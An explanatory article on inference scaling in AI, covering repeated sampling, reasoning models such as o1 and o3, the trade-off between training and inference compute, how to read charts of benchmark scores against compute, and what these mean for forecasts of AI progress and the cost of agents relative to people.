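# Inference scaling and what it changes in AI forecasting and compute governance

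## How extra computation at run time improves a model's answers

Inference scaling means getting better results from the same AI model by letting it do more computation on each task. It became a main route to better AI in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, the first "reasoning model". Forecasters who project AI progress from the growth of computing power have had to take account of it, and so have lawmakers who base rules on the computing power used to make a model.

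A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge by the token. Training compute is the computation a developer uses once, to make the model, and is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation the finished model uses each time it works on a task. A model performs roughly two operations for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for every token it processes, so writing ten times as much on a problem takes about ten times the inference compute.

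The first and usually largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Later stages include reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training process rewards good results.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compares a model to an employee. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, he likens more training to more years of schooling, and more inference to more time for each job. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he added that a model that answers at once is like someone who has to dictate a client's report in one go. With 100 minutes instead of ten, that person can write a draft, criticise it and move things around. The employer has to pay for the extra 90 minutes with every report,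 but doesn't have to pay for the schooling again each time.

A model can use extra computation either to make one long attempt or to make many attempts, from which a person or a program picks the best.

### Many attempts

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question put twice can produce two different answers. Suppose one try at a problem succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

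1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The table works this out for three problems of different difficulty, and for a small test made up of all three.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Average of the three | 4% | 25% | 58% | 88% | nearly 100% |

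Each column multiplies the number of tries by ten, as on a logarithmic axis. Plotted this way, each problem's result follows an S-curve that starts near zero, climbs steeply and then levels off. A problem that is ten times harder has almost the same curve, moved one column to the right, because for small *p* the result depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and *k*. The bottom row averages easy and hard problems, which makes the climb more gradual. Its score rises by 21 to 32 percentage points with each tenfold increase in tries until it nears the top. A benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) usually mixes difficulties too, so its curve can look nearly straight for a long stretch.

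In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic measurement by drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem from several models on mathematics and programming tests. They recorded "coverage", the share of problems that at least one answer solved, and it rose smoothly with the number of answers on all five main tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults from public code repositories, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02% with one answer to 7.1% with 10,000. For models from the same family, coverage followed S-curves of much the same shape at different horizontal positions. The formula implies this pattern if a better model mostly has a higher *p*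 on each problem.

Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also cost less than single attempts with a stronger one. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults in SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, fixed 24% for $39. But repetition doesn't help if *p* is zero or effectively zero. The older Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

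A larger limitation is that a user still has to find the correct answer among the samples, whereas coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct. A program can check code that comes with tests, or formal proofs, so extra coverage turns directly into extra solved problems. Ordinary mathematics questions have no such checker. On MATH, a set of word problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They then tried to pick the correct answers without knowing the solutions, either by majority vote or with a second model that scores each candidate. Over the same range, the largest improvement with either method was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

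Voting levels off because more votes only give a more accurate estimate of which answer the model produces most often. If that answer is wrong, more votes won't correct it. The gains come early. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, show that voting raised the MATH score of an earlier model, Minerva, from 33.6% to 50.3%, and that voting flattens at under 100 samples. Brown and colleagues give about 100 samples in one place and several hundred in another. All of these figures are far below the 10,000 samples over which coverage kept growing.

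### One long attempt

The other route is to have the model write out its working, a "chain of thought", before it answers. Researchers could already get short chains in 2022 by asking for them. With o1, OpenAI used RL to make long chains productive. The model attempted problems and was rewarded for good results, which made the habits behind those results more frequent. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, lists some of the habits the model learned: noticing and correcting its errors, breaking hard steps into easier ones, and changing approach when the current one was failing.

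OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret. *o1 a technical primer*, a reconstruction from public statements, describes the result as implicit search: the model explores possibilities and backs out of dead ends within one continuous text, without an outside program managing a tree of possibilities. An advantage over repeated sampling is that later parts of the chain can make use of earlier mistakes, while independent samples share no information. The Chinese company DeepSeek saw longer reasoning emerge when it trained its own model, R1-Zero. According to the Stanford CS224R slides, accuracy and response length rose together during reinforcement learning.

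OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, against inference compute. Accuracy rose from roughly 20% to roughly 80% as inference compute grew about 100-fold. These scores are for single attempts, so the improvement doesn't come from picking the best of several. OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the horizontal axis, so the chart shows the ratio of compute between points but not how much compute was used at any of them.

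The two routes also combine. On the 2024 AIME, where GPT-4o averaged 12%, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when OpenAI took the majority answer of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Selection also matters in programming. Under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allow 50 submissions per problem, a version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points with a selection strategy, compared with an average of 156 for random submissions. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

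The models o1 and its successor o3, which became known for expensive results on the ARC-AGI puzzle test, are now historical. They drew so much interest from forecasters because of doubts at the time about how much further pre-training could improve models. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, and many projections assumed that this growth would continue. In late 2024 the press reported that models substantially larger than GPT-4 were bringing leading labs only modest practical gains, perhaps because good training text was running short. Ord told 80,000 Hours that this account was "somewhat disputed", and it is still hard to verify from outside the labs.

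The forum user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including RL. This is consistent with slower growth in training compute, but a reply to the post points out that the wording leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. The figure also doesn't show whether larger training runs would have been worthwhile. Still, if training compute was growing more slowly, forecasters needed to know how far inference compute could replace it.

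### The exchange rate between the two

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave the first clean measurement of how extra computation at run time improves performance. Jones trained about 200 small networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks used AlphaZero, a method that combines a trained network with a search through possible moves, so Jones could vary the training compute and the size of the search during play separately. For any one network, playing strength rose along an S-curve as the search grew. Across networks, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15 for the same playing strength, down to the minimum, where the search looks at a single position. Ten times more compute during play had about the same effect as seven times more training compute.

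Jones was surprised that the two numbers were so close, because he had expected that improving play would take much less compute during a game than during training. His explanation was that search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson reached a similar range for a wider set of techniques in a 2023 report for the research group Epoch AI. Their rule of thumb is that a developer can typically cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times more compute on inference, though they warned that the rate varies a good deal between techniques and domains. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats both the rule and the warning. This work is the source of Ord's figure that ten times more inference is worth about three to ten times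 more pre-training. The gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude.

Those estimates predate reasoning models. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used published benchmark scores to check whether the estimates still hold. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with more training compute reached with 111,300. He gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the older range. Tokens are an imperfect measure of inference compute because a smaller model uses less computation per token. If the models with less training compute were also smaller, the true gap in inference compute was less than a factor of 14.

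The exchange rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, one of which had taken nine times more compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. A single exchange rate is therefore useful for rough estimates about AI in general, but unreliable for any particular task.

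He found a plateau among the models released in each half-year he examined, though on most benchmarks the plateau came at larger token budgets for later releases. However, his curves join averages over different models rather than following one model as its budget rises, so some of the flattening may come from which models happened to use the most tokens.

### Scaling past the range of training

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, another essay for Forethought, Tillman (2026) proposes an explanation for why there is a plateau and why it would move, based on how much compute the model used per task during training. Suppose RL taught a model to reason in chains of up to 100,000 tokens. Extra tokens might help only up to that length, or performance might keep improving with chains of a million or a billion tokens, far longer than any the model was trained on. Tillman calls the second case "compute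 extrapolation".

Tillman's exact definition sets the boundary, *N*, so that 99% of the total training compute went to tasks that each used less than *N*. This keeps outliers from determining the boundary, since a model would learn little from a single training task that used an enormous amount of compute. Two numbers describe what happens beyond *N*. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which improvement ends, so a model that gets better up to 20 times *N* has a ceiling of 20. The slope is the rate of improvement past *N* divided by the rate before it. If accuracy rose ten points per tenfold increase in compute before *N* and rises five points after it, the slope is 0.5.

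Tillman places o1 and DeepSeek's R1 in the first group, where the training range limits how much run-time compute is useful. He says laboratories first became good at compute extrapolation in the twelve months before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects high ceilings to be easier to achieve in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognise partial progress, and thinks that in many cases there may be no absolute ceiling.

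Public measurements are compatible with this but do not establish it. The model evaluator METR (2026) saw some reason to believe that new models make their biggest difference at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any level of spending. The outward shift of the plateau in Ruiloba Portilla's data supports the same interpretation. Yet both patterns would also appear if developers had trained newer models on longer tasks, which would raise *N* and leave extrapolation unchanged. Distinguishing the two explanations requires the distribution of compute per task during training, which outsiders do not have.

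## How to read a chart of performance against inference compute

Charts of inference scaling usually have a benchmark score on the vertical axis and compute, tokens or dollars on the horizontal one. Ord wrote his essay for Forethought partly because he had seen many people get excited about o1 and o3 after misreading such charts.

### The horizontal axis

The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Ord calls charts of this kind "log-x charts". Most readers are more used to a logarithmic vertical axis, as in plots of Moore's law, where a straight line means that the quantity plotted is growing exponentially. On a log-x chart, a straight line means that compute is growing exponentially while the score rises steadily.

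Any two points on the line show how much more compute a given gain in performance takes. On OpenAI's chart for o1, the score rises from about 20% to about 80% as compute increases a hundredfold, which is 30 percentage points per tenfold increase, or about nine per doubling. Each additional point takes about 8% more compute, because 10^(1/30) is about 1.08. These increases compound, so reaching 80% takes slightly more than twice as much compute as reaching 70%, and the last ten points account for more than half of the total.

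Ord finds this disappointing. Exponentially rising compute is typical of brute force, which means trying the same basic approach over and over. The repeated-sampling curves of Brown and colleagues also look fairly straight between about 20% and 80%, so we can't tell from the shape of o1's curve whether it does better than brute force. Ord guessed that it does, because otherwise it would hardly have taken so long to develop. o1 also scored this well with single attempts, which suggests the same.

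A reader needs the dollar amounts as well as the slope, because costs that grow exponentially can stay affordable over many doublings if they start low enough. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reported that each doubling of tokens added about the same amount to success rates on hacking tasks. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost only about $10, and the most expensive less than $60.

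The vertical axis matters too, because a percentage score doesn't measure an amount of work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would need, and finds that the two rise roughly in proportion. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people minutes, hours and days. Its curve would look straight on a log-x chart even if the agent always used the same number of tokens per hour of human work. The exponential growth in compute would come from the spread of task lengths, not from wasted compute. This substantially qualifies Ord's pessimism, but the evidence covers only software and hacking tasks, and the proportionality is loose. AISI's round figures are thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, which would mean that token use rises faster than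 task length.

### Comparing models at equal cost

In December 2024, OpenAI presented o3 using a chart with a logarithmic x-axis. The chart showed scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but had been very hard for language models. No version of o1 on the chart scored above 32%. The two versions of o3 scored 76% and 88%, and many people concluded that AI had made an enormous jump in three months.

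The chart has no budget at which both models were scored. Ord calculated that the cheaper o3 run used more than ten times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and the expensive run more than 1,000 times as much. The expensive run was estimated at the time to cost about $3,000 a puzzle. Ord put the cost of having a person solve one at $3, and ARC Prize, the nonprofit that maintains the benchmark and has paid people to solve the puzzles, puts it at about $5.

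ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives token counts for two runs of o3. The low-compute run took six samples per puzzle and the high-compute run took 1,024, and in both a sample averaged about 56,000 tokens. So o3 used the extra compute to make more attempts, not to think for longer in each one. This raised the score by 12 points for about 170 times the compute, or roughly five points per tenfold increase, though gains are bound to shrink as a score gets closer to 100%.

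ARC Prize has changed its cost estimates twice because OpenAI never published a price for the version ARC Prize tested. Each estimate applies another model's price to the same tokens.

| Date of estimate | Basis | Cost per puzzle, 76% run | Cost per puzzle, 88% run |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | First estimate | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | Price of o1-pro | about $200 | up to $30,000 |
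| December 2025 | Price of o3-pro | $26 | $4,560 |

The tenfold rise in the middle row got a lot of attention, including in Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*, but ARC Prize has since reversed it. One row of ARC Prize's results still seems to use the March price. The page now lists the cheaper run on 400 public puzzles at $66,772, while Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded its original cost as $6,677.

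The reversal also undercuts an argument Ord (2025) made in April. At the higher prices, o3 was barely above the trend of the o1 models, and he became less impressed with it. The price of the cheaper run is now back near $20, so his earlier reading applies again, that o3 probably improved on o1 at a given cost but the chart can't show by how much.

The chart exaggerates the jump in two other ways. It shows an o3 that OpenAI had trained on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training set, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. It also omits o1 Pro, which scored about 50% according to a list by ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 wasn't directly trained on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. These scores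 don't isolate the effect of the training, because the released model differed in other ways and could use less compute.

ARC Prize called the original result a genuine breakthrough and argued that GPT-4 could not have matched it with any amount of extra compute. This is compatible with Ord's view that the chart is weak evidence about the pace of progress. The chart showed that a score of 88% was possible at some price, but not how much better o3 was than o1 for the same money. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* noted that the price fell steeply within a year.

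Anthropic published a fairer kind of chart with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It plots the new model and its predecessor over the same range of steps on OSWorld, a test of using a computer. The two start at about the same score, but the newer model's score rises faster with more steps. ARC Prize now draws a line for each reasoning model across its effort levels, with cost per task on the horizontal axis. But its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run.

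### Separating training from longer thinking

Even at matched costs, a reader may want to know why a new reasoning model does better. RL may have improved the model's answers at any given length, or the model may be writing much longer answers, which cost more every time it is used.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord used public data to estimate how much of a reasoning model's improvement came from RL and how much from longer chains of thought. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores, which Epoch AI had measured at several thinking budgets, against the logarithm of the tokens it used. The points formed a nearly straight line. He then added a point for the model it presumably started from, the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The vertical gap between that point and the line is the gain from RL at equal tokens, and the remaining rise along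 the line is the gain from longer chains of thought.

| Benchmark | Points gained at equal tokens | Points gained from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest chains were about 30 times as long as the older model's, so they cost about 30 times as much. The AIME split is the least certain because a straight line fits poorly so close to zero. Ord also tried S-curves there, and the RL part was still smaller.

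As Ord points out, RL taught the model to use reasoning chains 30 times as long, so the 28 points on MATH needed both the training and the extra tokens. His split shows how much of the improvement carries a recurring inference cost, but not how well the older model would have done if allowed to write for longer.

It is also unclear whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the true starting point. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats this as an assumption, made plausible by Anthropic's description of the newer model as an upgraded version of the older one. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* states that the training data included public internet text up to November 2024, which is after the supposed base model came out, so Anthropic did at least some further training on newer data. Ord argues that this would only strengthen his conclusion, since any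 other improvement to the base model would inflate the gain credited to RL. His argument holds for improvements made after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already had some reasoning training, because the comparison would then understate RL's contribution.

Epoch AI used mostly the same data as Ord and attributed the gain about equally to training and longer output. It estimated how much additional pre-training would have produced the same scores, and compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. But even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older model, so some of the gain Epoch AI attributed to training came from longer output. Ord's comparison at equal tokens avoids this problem and is the better guide to who pays for the gain. It still covers only one pair of models from one company, on mathematics and science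 questions with definite answers. For later generations, outsiders can't separate the effect of more RL from that of the other improvements in each release.

### A higher plateau or a steeper slope

A new model can shift the whole curve to the left, reducing the compute needed for every score by the same factor. Ord doesn't regard this as great progress when the compute needed grows exponentially with the score. He would be more impressed by a higher plateau, say 80% where earlier models levelled off at 40%, or by a steeper slope. At 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much compute. If the slope doubles, it takes only ten times as much. He also wants charts to include a curve for brute force and one for humans.

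His standard is a good test of whether a method works better on hard problems, but it understates the value of models that need less compute. For a user with a fixed budget and the same slope of 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, a tenfold shift to the left raises the score by 30 points. A shift to the left can also look like a higher plateau if the chart ends while the curves are still rising.

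*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest data for applying the standard. The team, mostly at AISI, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. Each model made ten attempts per task, and in five of them it was told whether its answers were correct. It could submit repeatedly, and when an attempt grew too long, a summary of earlier work replaced the full text. The team also included existing results from two sets of hacking tests.

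The table shows the average gain from going beyond the largest budget typical for each benchmark. The last column divides this gain by the number of tenfold steps in the range.

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | about 6 |
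| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench may reflect its budget, which rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving at the limit. AISI's post on the same research starts from a lower budget and reports a much larger gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. It reports about 22% for Humanity's Last Exam and mathematics, though the exam's budget stopped at 5 million. The FrontierMath figure in the table is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems and has a margin of error of ±11 points.

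The HealthBench results show a true plateau within this set-up, with all six models levelling off within 16,000 tokens. The researchers suggest that the questions may depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, or that the automatic grader or the set-up may be at fault.

Like the coverage curves for repeated sampling, all of these curves count a model's best answer so far, so they can never fall. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer instead, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain in the table was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it.

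Newer models reached higher scores at the largest budgets on almost every benchmark, but whether their curves were also steeper depended on the task. The researchers ranked models by release date and by slope, and compared the two rankings using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.94 for a suite of 71 short hacking tasks and 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. With six models, 0.60 means that the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of 15 pairs. SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench showed no clear pattern, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.20. AISI's general statement that newer models gain more from extra compute therefore holds for about half of the benchmarks. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks.

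The improvements came mainly from solving more tasks and solving them more consistently, and less from using fewer tokens. This is closer to what Ord asked for than a curve that only shifted left would be. The researchers also ran a version of his brute-force comparison, splitting a fixed budget into ten short attempts and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, this beat one long attempt by 61% to 42%. On FrontierMath, the averages were close, and three of the newer models did better with one long attempt. The advantage of splitting the budget was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks.

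The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI calculates an 80% time horizon for its short hacking tasks, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with 80% probability. For the best recent models, this horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. Over the past year's models, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten the doubling time by a bit more than a third. A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so it holds back the newest models most.

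The 14-hour figure is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. METR quotes another AISI post as saying that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate. An estimate at 50 million tokens may therefore depend on a small number of failures.

### Choosing a measure

Whole curves are awkward to report, so most people reduce them to one number. In July 2026 METR compared ways of doing this. The simplest is to report the score at a fixed cost, as most benchmark results do. This works well if the curves have levelled off by that cost. Another is to report the cost of reaching a fixed score, which suits questions about falling prices but is undefined for a model that can't reach that score.

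The apparent progress between two models can depend heavily on the cost or score at which they are compared. Suppose an old model scores 20% for $1, 50% for $10 and 80% for $100, and a new one scores 20% for $1 and 80% for $10. The new model is no better at $1, but it scores 30 points higher at $10 and reaches 80% for a tenth of the price.

For tasks where each attempt either succeeds or fails, Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI found that on hard tasks, this cost first falls as the budget per attempt rises, because more attempts get far enough to succeed. It later rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

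Another measure, the "expenditure horizon", adds the human comparison that Ord wanted. It is the highest spending level at which an agent does at least as well as a person would with the same money. METR (2026) tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then started six agents from an existing record and found expenditure horizons between zero and about $3,000.

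METR calls the human cost estimate highly uncertain. It also found that the raw curves overstated the agents' progress, because they showed the best result so far and some of those results were lucky. When METR re-tested the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the apparent gains disappeared, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had made real improvements.

An expenditure horizon exists only where agents do better at low budgets and people do better at high ones. METR considered this a good description of agents at the time. If an agent is ahead at every budget, the two curves don't cross, so METR suggests comparing how much a person and an agent would each cost to reach the same score.

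## What inference scaling implies for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters who extend past trends in AI assume that the causes of those trends will continue. If the progress since 2024 came mostly from spending more on each task, it could slow once AI work costs as much as human work. Ord made this case in a series of essays. His argument depends on how much training can still improve models, whether AI agents are becoming more expensive relative to people, and how quickly the price of a given result falls.

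### Returns to more training

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) estimates the returns to RL from the chart OpenAI published with o1. One panel plots accuracy on AIME against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. A roughly 100-fold increase in RL compute raises accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in inference compute raises it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Ord's rule of thumb is that 10,000 times more RL compute improves performance as much as 100 times more inference compute.

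Ord rounded up his estimate. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,000 times more RL. A later OpenAI chart, which includes o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,000 times more. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its performance, which fits the rule because o3 had about ten times as much RL.

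Ord then asked how much more RL compute would produce a gain as large as one GPT generation. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Ord estimated that 1,000 times more inference would produce the same gain, and that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, which makes a million times more RL. This figure is much less certain. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that 10 to 100 times more inference can replace a tenfold increase in training, gives 10,000 to 100 million times more RL. Jones's results for Hex give about 50,000.

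RL improved models for little extra compute while it was a tiny part of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only about a tenth, yet improves performance as much as tripling the tokens used on every task. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that RL compute had matched pre-training compute for its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Ord thought the other leading companies were close to that point, and that after one more tenfold increase, further RL scaling would probably require large increases in total training compute.

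Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL helps largely by letting models use longer outputs well, but objects that the evidence on its returns is limited. Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In a study at much smaller scale, one RL method gained more than twice as much as GRPO, a common alternative, from each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. The study doesn't show that leading labs achieved this. But OpenAI had little reason to save compute on RL when it trained o1 and o3, so early charts probably understate what later training could do.

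The other part of the reply is that high costs may not last. Developers can train a smaller model to imitate the good reasoning of an expensive one, a process called distillation. The developer pays for the long reasoning once, and users then get similar answers for less. Models can also learn to reason more concisely. On FrontierMath, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by less than the token count, about threefold in eight months.

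Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given ability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but warned that distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. This decline is good evidence against the claim that users will keep paying high prices for existing abilities. It is weaker evidence about new abilities, unless laboratories can use distillation repeatedly to build stronger models as well as cheaper ones.

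Ord was also pessimistic because he thought pre-training had stalled. Epoch AI (2026) estimates, in figures updated in November, that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But that figure combines pre-training with RL, and a six-year average can hide a pause. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives more specific evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. He thinks Anthropic trained its Mythos model from scratch in a larger run than any before it, and repeats a rumour that the model has about five times as many parameters as the company's previous largest models.

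Mythos delivered about six months of progress in three months on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Progress then returned to its earlier rate over the next two months. This pattern is what we would expect if occasional large pre-training runs still produce jumps, although the evidence is only one jump and a rumour about the model's size. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training could produce no further gains.

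### The cost of agents relative to people

Forecasters often use METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models complete half the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord divided an agent's spending on a task at its time horizon by the number of hours a person would need, which gives an hourly cost comparable to a wage.

Ord read the costs from a METR chart of time horizon against spending. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour at any task length. Each agent's hourly cost was lowest at a particular task length, and this minimum ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Beyond that length, the hourly cost rose. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it would fail half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour.

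Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, in which case practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He had doubts about the OpenAI figures because METR had estimated them from o1's prices, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates two reasons why an agent's cost per task can rise: the tasks get larger, or the agent becomes more expensive relative to a person doing the same task. Suppose an agent does a one-hour job for $4 when a person would charge $120, and a later agent does a ten-hour job for $40 when a person would charge $1,200. The cost is ten times higher, but both agents cost about 3% as much as the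 person. This kind of growth can continue for as long as agents keep getting better at long tasks. If the later agent had cost $400 instead, its share of the person's price would have risen from about 3% to a third. Another tenfold rise in that share would make the agent more than three times as expensive as the person.

Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts in its post use invented data, so the post clarifies the question but doesn't establish how much of the progress was sustainable.

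Anders Cairns Woodruff then tested the idea on METR's records by dividing the cost of the tokens each agent used by what a person would have charged for the same task. For successful runs on tasks close to a model's time horizon, recent models typically cost about 3% as much as people. This ratio did not rise as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

Woodruff also calculated an affordable horizon, the longest task a model had at least a 50% chance of completing within a set fraction of what a human would cost. This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with caps between 1/4 and 1/32 of the human cost and with no cap. Tighter caps excluded some models, but enough recent ones stayed within them to keep the trend almost unchanged.

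The two analyses differ so much because Ord divided a spending limit by a time horizon. METR's chart shows the horizon an agent reaches under each limit, counting unfinished runs as failures. METR estimates that horizon by fitting a curve to tasks of all lengths, so successes on very long tasks can raise it. GPT-5's horizon rose from about 2 hours to 3.5 hours mainly because higher limits let it finish some tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method therefore divides the budget for a very long task by the length of a much shorter one.

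In Woodruff's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, but it reached a horizon in that range only with a spending limit above $10. Across models, Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median cost of successes near the horizon. An error that varies this much between models can also create a false trend, and Ord's upward trend relied heavily on o3 and GPT-5, the two models with the doubtful prices.

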